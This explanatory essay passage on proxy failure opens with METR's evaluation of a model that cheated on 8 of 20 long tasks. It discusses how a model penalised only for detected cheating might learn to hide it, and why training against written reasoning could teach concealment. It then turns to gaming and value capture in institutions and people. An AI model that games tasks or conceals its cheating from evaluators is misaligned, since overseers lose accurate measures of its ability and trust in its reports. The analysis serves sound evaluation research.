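Suppose a model attempts 20 long tasks, solves 6 honestly, fails 6 honestly and cheats on 8. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if the evaluator discards those 8 tasks and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. Even perfect detection of cheating would leave the model's ability uncertain, because it might have solved all 8 honestly or none of them. Discarding the tasks assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the others. In METR's case, it also removed all the data for several of the long tasks that were most informative about the time horizon.

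METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It believes the model was not much more capable than the best existing systems, but bases this on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. Even the lowest figure could be too high, because any cheating METR missed counted as success. METR adds that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the post, although METR says their review didn't change its conclusions.

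A lower rate of detected cheating in the next model could mean that it cheats less or that it hides its cheating better. METR says it could become more concerned about dangerous behaviour if future models showed far fewer signs of it, because they might have learned to avoid detection. In the student example, when the examiner catches 20 per cent of dishonest points, each one carries a burden of 2.5, more than that of studying. If the student learns to hide the cheating and the rate falls to 10 per cent, the burden falls to 1.5, less than that of studying. Similarly, a developer who penalises only the cheating it detects may teach a model either to work honestly or to hide its cheating. METR therefore welcomes OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, since such training could teach the model to conceal its intentions.

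### Is proxy failure built in?

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, a 2023 article by Yohan John and co-authors, argues that proxy failure is an inherent risk in every system that pursues a goal, including brains and animals as well as institutions. Whenever such a system selects or rewards by an imperfect measure, they wrote, the resulting pressure tends to make the measure a worse approximation of the goal. The rats in the title refer to colonial Hanoi, where the authorities paid for rat tails and some people cut off the tails and let the rats keep breeding.

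John and co-authors use "proxy failure" for any such divergence and note that it is often only partial. Their claim is therefore weaker than it may sound, because a measure under pressure to diverge from its goal may still track it. A peacock's tail can remain a fair sign of health if growing a large one burdens a sick bird more than a healthy one. The same condition applies in the student example, where the cheat corresponds to the sick bird.

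*Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, a reply to the article from Zeb Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, argues that a diverse and changing pool of agents limits proxy failure. If schools teach in many different ways, for example, a trick that raises scores will not spread to all of them at once, and the schools that didn't adopt it can serve as models when its harm becomes clear. But rewarding all schools strongly on the same measure can destroy that diversity, because the schools that exploit the measure best will attract the most money and imitators.

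Competition can provide another check. A company that pays its sales staff for contracts that customers soon cancel will lose money, and must eventually change the bonus or close. This check works slowly, and it hardly works at all on a public body that nobody will close. John and co-authors give a good reason to expect attempts at gaming wherever a reward depends on an imperfect measure, but how far the measure drifts from the goal depends on how hard it is to game and what checks exist, which vary from case to case.

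### When people come to want the score

A teacher who drills pupils for a bonus may know that drilling isn't the same as teaching. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a different danger, *value capture*, in which someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and lets that version take over. For example, a runner who bought a watch to get healthier might, a year later, walk round her kitchen on a sore knee to reach 10,000 steps.

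She isn't gaming the step count, because she isn't trying to fool anybody. Making cheating harder would not help her, and an audit of her health would help only if she still cared about the result. Taking away the reward may not help either, since she now values the number itself. The same can happen to the person who sets the target. A head teacher who now thinks exam results are all there is to education has no reason to commission a second test, or to stop using the target when scores rise and learning doesn't.

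People can reasonably want simple scores. A step count can get someone out of a chair when a vague wish to be healthy would not, and players can pursue points wholeheartedly for an evening and forget them the next day. Nguyen is concerned about scores that people don't stop pursuing, particularly those an institution designed for everybody, which fit no one's life exactly. The runner can check whether she is still able to set her score aside by asking whether she would miss the day's target to rest her knee.
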